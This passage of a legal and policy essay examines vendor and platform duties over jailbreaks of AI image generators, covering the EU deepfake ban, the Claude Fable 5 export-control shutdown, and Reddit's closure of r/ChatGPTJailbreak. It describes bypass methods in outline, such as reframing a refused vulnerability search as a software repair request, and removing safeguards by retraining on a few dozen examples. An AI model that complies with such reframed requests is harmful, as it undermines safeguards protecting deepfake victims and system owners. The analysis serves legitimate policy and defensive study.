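- The vendor lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that the vendor observes or that others report.

A jailbreak prompt fits this description well, because a user who pastes in a few words hasn't modified anything. The regulation's preamble also says that vendors should prepare for foreseeable attempts to get around their safeguards and respond when somebody reports one. The preamble only helps courts interpret the law, but the duty to correct reported misuse is in the binding text.

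People will probably argue over the word "reproducible" because the regulation gives no minimum success rate. It is unclear, for example, whether a prompt that works only 5% of the time would count. The Commission may clarify this in guidelines, but Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that these are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's older guidelines on forbidden AI practices don't cover the new ban.

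The definition of the forbidden content is narrow. This is how the ban would probably apply to the types of picture in earlier cases:

| Picture | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude deepfake of a singer | Yes | It shows an identifiable person's intimate parts |
| Real woman in an ordinary bikini | Usually not | The bikini covers the intimate parts |
| Sexual image of a real child | Yes, if it meets the EU's definition of child sexual abuse material | That part of the ban has its own definition |
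| Invented woman, murdered | No | She isn't identifiable, and gore isn't sexual content |
| Real woman with her hijab removed | No | It shows no intimate parts |

Much of what Grok posted in January would have been legal under this ban, because many of the pictures showed people in swimwear or underwear, and the preamble expressly excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. It counts exposed buttocks as an intimate part, so the ban could still cover some of the bikini pictures. A vendor that wanted only to comply with the ban could allow most of the others, although the women in them might have claims under privacy law.

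The ban treats users more leniently than vendors. It applies to a "deployer" only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden content, so someone who gets such a picture by accident hasn't broken it. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager at home who uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image would therefore have to answer under criminal law instead.

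### Reports, deadlines and fines

The duty to correct reported misuse gives people who find image bypasses some new leverage. Under the ban, an email describing a working deepfake prompt is evidence that the vendor knew about the misuse, so doing nothing becomes risky. The same is true of a prompt the vendor finds in its own records.

The vendor doesn't have to search social media for jailbreak prompts. The preamble lists detecting abuse and providing channels to report it among the measures a vendor *could* take, particularly if it runs the system through its own website or platform. But a vendor that never looks for public jailbreak prompts would find it hard to argue that its safeguards take foreseeable misuse into account.

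The law is harder to apply to open-weight models. The European Union requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the vendor released the system. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards might also count as a "significant technical modification", which would take the retrained model outside this part of the ban. A few dozen training examples can be enough to remove the safeguards, so a court would have to decide whether such an easy change is significant.

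The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the ban against companies that built both the model and the product that runs on it, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT's image generator. It also covers AI systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. National authorities handle most other cases, including small "nudify" apps that run on another company's model.

The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium's parliament hasn't set a date to vote on its draft law.

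If the AI Office finds a violation, it can order the vendor to comply within a "reasonable period" set in the order. It must first send the vendor its preliminary findings, and the vendor can respond or offer binding commitments. When a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. This procedure is far too slow to stop a surge like the 4.4 million images that Grok's account posted in nine days, so it can only make vendors more careful beforehand.

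The possible fines are a strong reason for care. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum for breaking the ban as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A vendor that ignores an order can also face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily revenue. For an imaginary company with revenue of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day:

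- Maximum fine: €36.5 billion × 0.07 = €2.56 billion
- Maximum daily penalty: €100 million × 0.05 = €5 million
- Maximum penalty for 30 days of delay: €5 million × 30 = €150 million

The ban also complicates testing. To check that a patch stops its model from producing child abuse images, a vendor may have to ask the model for them. The preamble says legitimate tests of this kind can qualify for an exception, but only where national law provides a defense. A company with staff in several countries could therefore commit a crime in one office by running a test that is lawful in another.

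### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines count a large enough image model as general-purpose. The marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's rules for these models apply to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

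Vendors of ordinary general-purpose models mostly have to provide documentation, publish a summary of their training data and respect copyright, none of which requires them to patch a jailbreak. The duties relevant to jailbreaks apply to models with "systemic risk", whose vendors must test them against attacks, assess and reduce their systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A stand-alone image generator may fall below this threshold, while a chatbot that also draws pictures is more likely to exceed it.

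The Code of Practice explains how vendors can meet these duties. Companies that sign it have 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, to send a first report of a serious incident, but no deadline to fix the cause. The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Vendors must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, so sexual deepfakes could count. Even so, the Code mostly pushes vendors to plan for catastrophes. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, drew mainly on the Code for its example safety framework, which is also about catastrophic risks.

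The Code has limited legal force. When it opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the European Union's 2026 regulation, a vendor that signs is not presumed to comply with the law, although vendors can rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order a vendor to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The December ban gives the Commission a more direct rule against image abuse, with a larger fine.

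### Britain and the United States

British law mainly targets people who create or request intimate images without consent. The ban on doing so, in force since February, doesn't require vendors to patch anything. In January 2026 the government said it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to stop companies from supplying tools designed to make such images. As announced, this proposal is narrower than the EU ban because it wouldn't cover a general image generator with a weak filter, which isn't designed to undress people.

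California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 1, 2026. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But it concerns catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons that could kill many people, so a viral deepfake prompt wouldn't qualify. AB 621 covers sexual deepfakes. It applies to companies that keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does, and gives them 30 days to stop. Under this rule, a vendor that rents its model to a nudify app could have to cut off the customer, but not necessarily patch the model.

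Consumer protection law is broader and vaguer. States generally forbid unfair and deceptive business practices, and the lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon over Grok rely on such laws. If a vendor advertises its image generator as safe while knowing about a bypass it hasn't fixed, a prosecutor has a simple argument that the advertising is deceptive. A vendor that makes no safety claims is harder to sue for deception, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to say less about their safeguards.

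### Can an injured person sue over a missing patch?

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless. The damage can include medically recognized psychological harm. A vendor can also be liable for a defect that appears after release because it failed to supply a safety update, and its liability isn't reduced if somebody else helped cause the harm.

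All of that seems to favor the victim of a deepfake, because the vendor controls the model and chose not to patch it, even though it didn't write the prompt. However, the directive's preamble says that product liability shouldn't apply to the content of digital files, such as media files. The vendor would argue that the picture, not the software, hurt the victim. The victim would reply that the defect was in the software that made the picture. I think the victim has the better argument, but no court has yet considered it under the new directive.

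US courts are still deciding whether an AI system counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead because design flaws could make the company's app a defective product. The parties settled in January 2026, so there was no verdict.

### The Fable 5 case

The US government responded to the Fable 5 bypass much faster than any process in these laws. Its response began with a private report from Amazon, not a viral post.

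Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with the less restricted Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers then tested how the models handled software containing security flaws, some already public and others planted by the researchers. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for flaws but complied with an ordinary request to repair the software. The researchers then turned its answers into test programs by hand, in several steps.

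On June 12 at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, even those inside the United States or employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Sacks also said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. A senior official accuses the company of not taking the request seriously in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close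 to Anthropic told the outlet that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Both accounts may describe the same phone call. Declining to withdraw a product within 90 minutes without seeing the evidence could look like a refusal to one side and ordinary caution to the other. Nobody has published a record of the call that would settle the question.

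Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* calls the bypass narrow and says it revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company objected that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later ran tests that supported its claim about other models, but it had an obvious interest in the result.

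Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's paper after Anthropic showed it to her and asked for her opinion. She wrote on X that what it described was "not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026). She thought the researchers had used the model the way defenders of computer systems need to use it. Kahn (2026) reports that she considered the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers. She also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse at repairing software.

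Anthropic's patch partly confirms Moussouris's prediction. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but, as she had warned, it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. In a later essay, Moussouris still complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

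The government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Anthropic restored access the next day, after 19 days offline.

### Did the government have the power to do this?

The order had a plausible legal basis, but it stretched export law in several ways. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is the department's power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is its power to require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

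The main difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive a copy of it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department issued opinions that did not treat remote use of software as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. Rozenshtein thinks the department could more easily control the model's parameters, or perhaps dangerous answers. But controlling the parameters wouldn't have affected ordinary users, because they never leave Anthropic's servers.

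The order was also unusually broad. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that, although it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual reason to worry. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted it within three weeks, which left a court little time to rule.

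Other critics objected to the process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the order or explain why it had singled out one company. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order, according to CyberScoop. That history doesn't prove the government acted out of hostility. But without published criteria, other vendors couldn't tell which bypasses would get their own models shut down.

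The case may also discourage private reports. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to talk to the government about weaknesses. Someone who finds a weakness might also hesitate to report it if a report meant to get one behavior fixed could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people.

The case is a weak precedent for image generators because the government relied on a danger to national security, and a prompt that produces a fake nude of a classmate doesn't create one. But the case shows that a vendor with a strong enough reason can withdraw a model within hours and produce a targeted patch in under three weeks.

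### What would a reasonable vendor do?

Many of these rules depend on what is "reasonable", which regulators and courts could judge by comparing a vendor's safeguards with those other vendors already use. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July, lists attacks that an advanced model should withstand, based entirely on defenses that at least some vendors already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the four models FAR.AI tested.

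A gap that large makes it hard for the weakest vendors to claim that better protection is impossible or unaffordable. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, and passing it doesn't certify that a model is secure. The tests covered chemical, biological and cyber threats, among others, but not sexual images. A vendor of image models would need to test against a different list of attacks, including prompts that come with a photograph of a real person.

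Copying other vendors isn't always enough, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court said they should have. Similarly, taking two months to patch a deepfake prompt wouldn't be reasonable just because every image vendor took that long.

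The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed a formula for carelessness. A person is negligent for skipping a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. For a prompt that is already in use, *P* × *L* is simply the harm that the vendor expects a patch to prevent.

Take the earlier example of a deepfake prompt, where a patch would prevent 162 pictures a day. Suppose the patch costs $50,000 and wrongly blocks 5,000 harmless requests a day, each of which costs somebody 10 cents' worth of annoyance. Over 30 days:

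- Cost of the patch: $50,000 + (5,000 × $0.10 × 30) = $65,000
- Pictures prevented: 162 × 30 = 4,860
- Break-even harm per picture: $65,000 ÷ 4,860 = about $13

The patch is worth making if the average picture does more than $13 of harm. Few people would put the harm of a sexual deepfake that low, so a vendor that knew about this prompt and waited a month would have a hard time defending itself. The annoyance figure is a guess, but even at $1 a request the break-even point would be only about $41.

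The same formula explains why the two sides in the Fable 5 dispute reached such different conclusions. The legal arguments matter, but they disagreed mainly about how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. If the government was right that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, the possible loss was enormous, and even a global shutdown could have been justified. If other models could do the same thing, the shutdown prevented very little and deprived a huge number of people of a useful product.

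Vendors have also made promises that go beyond the law. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and that it will begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, covers AI safety more generally. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the business behind Grok, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could usefully check how long each vendor took to fix reported bypasses, but a victim can't sue a company merely for breaking a voluntary promise to the White House.

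Auditors will also need a way to tell good safeguards from bad ones. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, finds that there is no agreed method even for biological threats, which vendors have studied far more closely than image abuse.

Under the EU ban's preamble, a vendor's safeguards need only sufficiently reduce the likelihood of forbidden pictures, not block every bypass. The text separately requires vendors to correct the misuse they learn about, which they can do promptly even when they failed to predict the prompt. Vendors object, correctly, that they can't block every bypass. A law that punished them for each one would force them either to withdraw their products or to refuse a great many harmless requests.

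Moussouris's objection is harder to answer, because some patches remove something people legitimately need, but it applies much less to patches that block sexual pictures of real people. A programmer has good reasons to ask a model to find and repair a flaw, whereas hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a nude picture of a stranger. If a vendor can't write a precise filter quickly, it can stop its generator from making revealing edits to any photograph of a person until it has one. This would inconvenience some legitimate users, such as swimwear shops, for a week or two.

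## What must a social platform do about posts that share bypasses?

Platforms have clear legal duties about many of the pictures people make with a bypass, but very few about the prompts. A platform in the EU, Britain or the United States generally has to remove a fake nude of a real person after a proper complaint, but it can usually decide for itself whether to remove a post that contains only the prompt. Reddit relied on its own rules when it closed a jailbreak forum with more than 229,000 members in December 2025.

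### Three kinds of post

Suppose a user finds a prompt that makes an image generator produce realistic nudes of real people. The user could post the prompt alone, the prompt with a nude of a woman who didn't consent, or the nude alone.

| Post | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Usually lawful, but very large platforms must consider the risk | Illegal only if posting it amounts to a crime, such as assisting an offense | No duty to remove it |
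| Prompt with the nude | Must act on the nude after a notice | Must remove the nude swiftly once aware of it | Must remove the nude within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Nude alone | Must act after a notice | Must remove it swiftly once aware of it | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request |

A post that combines a jailbreak prompt with the picture it produced is probably the most harmful kind, because the picture shows other users that the prompt works. But a platform can often comply by deleting the picture and leaving the prompt online.

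The EU's Digital Services Act relies on other laws to define illegal content. A platform isn't liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about the post, and then it must act "expeditiously", with no fixed deadline. A notice gives the platform that knowledge if a careful platform could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint from the woman in a fake nude should easily pass that test, but a complaint about a few lines of prompt text rarely would. The EU's new ban on deepfake generators doesn't change this, because it applies to vendors and some professional users of AI, not people who post prompts.

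Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to fundamental rights. A lawful prompt can add to those risks, and a platform could respond by keeping it out of recommendations instead of deleting it. The maximum fine for breaching this duty is 6% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission's case about Grok on X was still open in early December 2026, but it concerns pictures, so it may not clarify what platforms must do when users share only prompts.

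Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take illegal content down swiftly once they know about it. For the most serious offenses, which include sharing intimate images without consent, they must also take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it at all. Jailbreak prompts are harder to judge. Helping someone commit an offense can itself be a crime, but the platform needs reasonable grounds to infer that the poster had the necessary intent or belief. A caption like "This works on the new model" isn't enough, though posting the same prompt in reply to someone who wants to make a nude image of a classmate is much stronger evidence. Posting the classmate's photograph and asking for a nude version can be illegal even if nobody answers, because Britain banned such requests in February.

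US law leaves platforms the most freedom. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts generally can't treat a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Section 230 also protects platforms that remove posts in good faith, but it doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions. The First Amendment limits what new restrictions Congress could add. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can't punish someone for advocating lawbreaking unless the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

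Detailed instructions can get less First Amendment protection. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Congress probably couldn't ban all discussion of jailbreaks, but a narrow law against knowingly helping someone make a sexual deepfake would have a better chance of being upheld.

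### Forty-eight hours

The Take It Down Act is the main US exception to this freedom. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to let people request the removal of intimate images posted without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. A platform must delete the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

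A two-day deadline is slow for a picture that is going viral. The most-viewed post in the Taylor Swift case was up for about 17 hours. If the rule had applied then, and Swift had complained the moment the post appeared, X could have left it up for another 31 hours and still met the deadline.

The duty to find copies is also limited to identical ones. If 50 people use one prompt to make 50 different nudes of the same woman, she may have to identify each picture. Removing the prompt might prevent more, but she has no right to demand its removal.

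The act covers nudity and sexual conduct but not an edit that puts someone in an ordinary bikini. In the US Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), eight senators asked six companies, including Reddit and X, whether their own rules cover "sexually suggestive but non-nude content". The senators also asked how the companies detect deepfakes, stop people from profiting from them and notify victims.

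Platforms may also remove too much. The act protects them when they delete a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, so deleting is usually the safer choice. A journalist who posts a redacted picture to criticize a vendor could have the post removed.

### Why Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Shen and colleagues were already collecting prompts from r/ChatGPTJailbreak in 2023. PiunikaWeb reports that the subreddit had over 229,000 members when Reddit banned it, and that a user on X complained of receiving no warning.

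The forum also had image prompts. The US Senate letter describes a Wired report in which a Reddit user asked others to alter a photograph of a woman in a sari so that she appeared to be wearing a bikini. Another user promptly made and shared the picture. According to Wired, Reddit's safety team removed both the request and the picture after the magazine pointed them out, and a spokesperson said Reddit's rules prohibit non-consensual intimate media, including this behavior.

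But the notice on the closed forum cited a different rule, Rule 8, which forbids breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. That sounds like a rule against spam or hacking. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that some prompts might disrupt Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI. This is possible, since AI companies that train on Reddit posts would also collect the prompts, but Reddit hasn't confirmed it.

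The rule Reddit applied matters to anyone who wants to run a similar forum, because a forum that banned photographs might be allowed to stay if the problem was pictures of real women, but not if it was the prompts. *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion piece from RoboRhythms, objects that Reddit gave no detailed justification and identified no specific harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give affected users a statement of reasons that includes the relevant facts and the rule they broke. A one-line notice to visitors wouldn't meet that requirement, although Reddit may have sent the moderators a fuller explanation.

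### What X and other platforms forbid

X changed its terms at about the same time. Its *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) summarizes the new terms, which took effect on January 15, 2026. The terms make users responsible for what they post and create, including prompts and outputs, and add "prohibitions against interfering with the services". The summary doesn't mention jailbreaking, but PiunikaWeb reports that the terms themselves forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls. A user who breaks the rule could lose their account.

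The clause most naturally protects X's own services. Using a jailbreak prompt on Grok would break it, but posting a prompt for ChatGPT on X doesn't interfere with anything X runs. X therefore seems to have acted mainly as a vendor defending its model, not as a host platform deciding what people may share. X has since updated its terms, and ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, lists a version dated October 9, 2026. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary doesn't mention jailbreaking, but it features only 10 of the 83 provisions, so the clause may still be there.

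X also applies some rules only where the law requires them. It may have to remove material that is harmful under local law in places such as the EU and Britain, but says the material will stay accessible elsewhere. Duong (2026), in *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, found that a January change to X's published enforcement rules appeared only in Britain. Blocking a prompt in one country achieves little, because someone abroad can copy and repost it.

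The written rules of four other platforms, as they stood in 2025, deal with intimate images more directly than with prompts:

| Platform | Rule on non-consensual intimate images | Closest rule for a prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | Forbids them, including AI-generated ones | Forbids hacking content, mainly pirated software and stolen accounts |
| Telegram | Forbids illegal pornography in public channels and bots | Forbids activities that are illegal in most countries |
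| GitHub | Forbids projects that encourage people to make them with AI | Allows security research but not direct support for unlawful attacks |
| YouTube | Forbids them and takes complaints about AI-generated likenesses | Forbids teaching hacking meant to cause serious harm, with exceptions for education |

GitHub's rule goes furthest because it can cover a tool or a prompt collection even if nobody has uploaded a picture. The other three platforms could remove a prompt for sexual deepfakes, but only by stretching broader rules written for other problems. A prompt that only makes a chatbot swear probably breaks none of these rules.

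Written rules also don't show how often a platform enforces them. ISD's *Telegram channels a key part of nonconsensual imagery ecosystem* (2026) describes Telegram as a place where people share tips for generating nonconsensual images and evade the controls of larger platforms. PiunikaWeb reports that GitHub has been removing repositories, but doesn't name them.

Advertising should be the easiest part to control, because the platform sells the space. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 344,000 ads for nudify apps from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026. It also sent legal demands to 46 companies. So many removals suggest that banning one advertiser doesn't keep others from trying.

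### Do bans on communities work?

Earlier Reddit bans shrank the banned communities and often improved how their former members behaved on Reddit. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues studied the 2015 ban of two hateful forums, r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, in *You Can't Stay Here*. Many members left Reddit. The use of hate words by members of r/fatpeoplehate fell by 90.63%, according to ITPro's *Reddit's ban on hate groups leads to far less abuse*.

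Reddit banned about 2,000 more forums in June 2020. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,828 regular users of 15 of these forums, comparing their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban. Of those who had been active elsewhere, 15.6% stopped posting. Software scored the rest as 6.6% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became over 70% more toxic. The study had no comparison group, so some of these changes may have happened without the ban. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) used nearly every Reddit comment to study the same event, and concluded that such bans can reduce hate speech without lowering engagement.

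A platform might be satisfied with those results, but the public also needs to know what people did after leaving. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, tracked two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted one and banned the other. They collected posts for 120 days on each side of the move:

| Community | People posting, before | People posting, after | Posts, before | Posts, after |
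|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The two communities lost 52% and 87% of their people, but posts fell by only 10% in one and rose by 15% in the other. The researchers report larger drops in posts, 55% and 73% of the daily average, because they measured the gap between trend lines at the moment of the move. Members they could match by username generally posted less after moving. The new sites were busy because the most active members had followed, rather than because the ban had made everyone more determined. In the r/The_Donald community, posts about its favorite targets also became more toxic.

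These studies measure hateful speech, which does harm where people read it, whereas a jailbreak prompt does harm when somebody uses it on a vendor's model. The prompt works equally well whether it is copied from Reddit, Discord or a text file, so one surviving copy may be enough. A ban can still mean that fewer people find the prompt by chance, and it breaks up the group that would help reword it after a patch.

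Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of the 229,000 members would try a new prompt, or 4,580 people. After the ban, suppose 15% of the members move to Discord and, because they are the keenest, 6% of them try it, or 2,061 people. The ban would then shrink the audience by 85% but reduce the number of people who try the prompt by only 55%.

Nobody has published figures like these for r/ChatGPTJailbreak. PiunikaWeb reported that some people were moving their prompts to Discord and decentralized platforms, but gave no counts. Mentions of moving are a poor substitute for such counts. In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, Ahmed (2026) studied Voat, a rival site that took in some banned Reddit communities. After the r/fatpeoplehate ban, activity in the corresponding Voat community rose from 180 posts and comments in 90 days to 46,750. The share that mentioned moving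 fell from 3.81% to 0.56%, presumably because people talked about other things once they had settled in.

A move can also be temporary. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) describes how members of Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, quickly gathered on Telegram after service providers cut the forum off. They returned soon after it came back online.

### The r/deepfakes precedent

The closest precedent is Reddit's 2018 ban of r/deepfakes, where people made fake pornography with face-swapping software. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reports that the subreddit had nearly 90,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it on February 7 and updated its rules on involuntary pornography. Discord and Twitter had already banned such videos, and the subreddit's members were setting up their own Discord channels and websites.

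One of those websites, MrDeepfakes, opened about a week later and lasted seven years. After it closed in 2025, deepfake posting grew on other sites. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) followed three of them for a year and found that each recorded more posts and contributors that year than MrDeepfakes ever had in total. The closure explains only part of that growth.

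This history is discouraging, but the deepfake makers of 2018 ran the software on their own computers, so no vendor could patch it. The vendor of a hosted image generator can make a prompt stop working overnight. A ban that slows the prompt's spread for only two weeks is useful if the vendor patches the weakness in that time, but the same delay achieves much less against software that people have already downloaded.

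People who lose access to a prompt may also turn to services built for the purpose. CIR's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* describes bots that sell fake nudes and can survive the removal of any one account, because their customers, payments and image generators are often elsewhere. Wired counted at least 50 such bots in 2024, with more than 4 million monthly users combined. Banning jailbreak prompts wouldn't affect these customers, because they don't need one to use the bots.

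### Leaving a prompt up or taking it down

The best reason to leave a prompt up is that vendors and researchers can see it. Gasmi and colleagues argue that defenders who watch only formal collections of attacks encounter each attack after a community has refined it. RoboRhythms makes a similar case for r/ChatGPTJailbreak, calling it an informal stress test. When Reddit bans a forum, it also makes all the old posts inaccessible, so researchers lose the record of which prompts appeared when.

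This argument depends on someone reading the posts. If OpenAI wasn't watching the forum, leaving the prompts up gave it no warning, while 229,000 members could still copy them. A vendor could also join the Discord servers the members moved to, although private groups are harder to find and may expel it.

Platforms also need to protect criticism. 404 Media describes a study that found 410,592 mentions of sexual deepfake tools on social media and other websites over five years. A keyword search would match both advertisements and warnings about the tools, so a platform that automatically deleted every match would silence many of the people trying to stop the abuse.

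The case for removing a prompt is strongest when it targets real people, and much weaker when it produces cartoon gore. The woman in the sari gained nothing from having her picture used to demonstrate a weakness, and researchers can study the prompt without a public copy. A platform should therefore remove a working prompt for sexual images of real people, even if it is posted without a picture.

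Platforms also have an option between these two. Reddit can quarantine a forum, which removes it from search results and the front page and warns visitors before they enter. Ahmed cites research that found quarantines greatly reduced recruitment but did little to change existing members' behavior. That result is disappointing for a hate forum but may be about right for one that shares mostly harmless jailbreaks, because fewer casual users would arrive while vendors could still read the posts.

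### Should platforms warn vendors?

None of the EU, British and US platform laws described here requires a platform to tell a vendor that a bypass is circulating. In their January letter, the senators asked nine sets of questions, none about warning the companies whose image generators made the pictures. Platforms may warn vendors informally, but an outsider can't tell how often.

The platform can see when a prompt first appeared, how many people have viewed it and which variants are spreading, while the vendor can see whether anyone is using it. A vendor that received the prompt from the platform could search its records and start on a patch the same day, without waiting for a researcher or a journalist to report it.

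Platforms already share warnings about other dangers. Through Lantern, a program the Tech Coalition started in 2023, technology companies exchange information about accounts and behavior linked to child sexual exploitation. US law also requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse. Both arrangements show that a platform can pass on a warning without publishing it, though neither was designed for jailbreak prompts.

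A platform's duty to warn the vendor could begin when a moderator removes or restricts a post because of the prompt in it. The platform would have to save the prompt before deleting the post so the vendor could test it. Within a day, say, the platform would send the vendor the prompt's wording, the date it first appeared, the number of views and any known variants, but it wouldn't need to identify the poster. It would send any sexual images of children in the post only to the authorities.

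Vendors might be able to handle the number of reports. Gasmi and colleagues collected 198 prompts in five months, or about 1.3 a day. The true number is higher, but even 20 times as many would be 26 a day, shared among several vendors. Most of the work would be sorting out duplicates. If a platform forwarded every post containing the word "jailbreak", the useful reports would be hard to find.

Some vendors have no channel for reports, so a duty on platforms to report bypasses would need a matching duty on vendors to accept the reports. Some platforms also belong to companies that compete with other vendors. Google owns YouTube and makes Gemini, Microsoft owns GitHub and sells image generation, and X shares an owner with Grok. Each could learn of a weakness that affects its rivals and patch only its own product. The rule should therefore require a platform to warn, at the same time, every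 vendor it knows to be affected, including its own parent or sister company.

The vendor should tell the platform when it has a patch. If the prompt doesn't target real people, the platform could hide it only until then and restore it afterward for researchers and critics. Someone may still find a variant, but the platform would no longer be distributing a prompt it knew worked.
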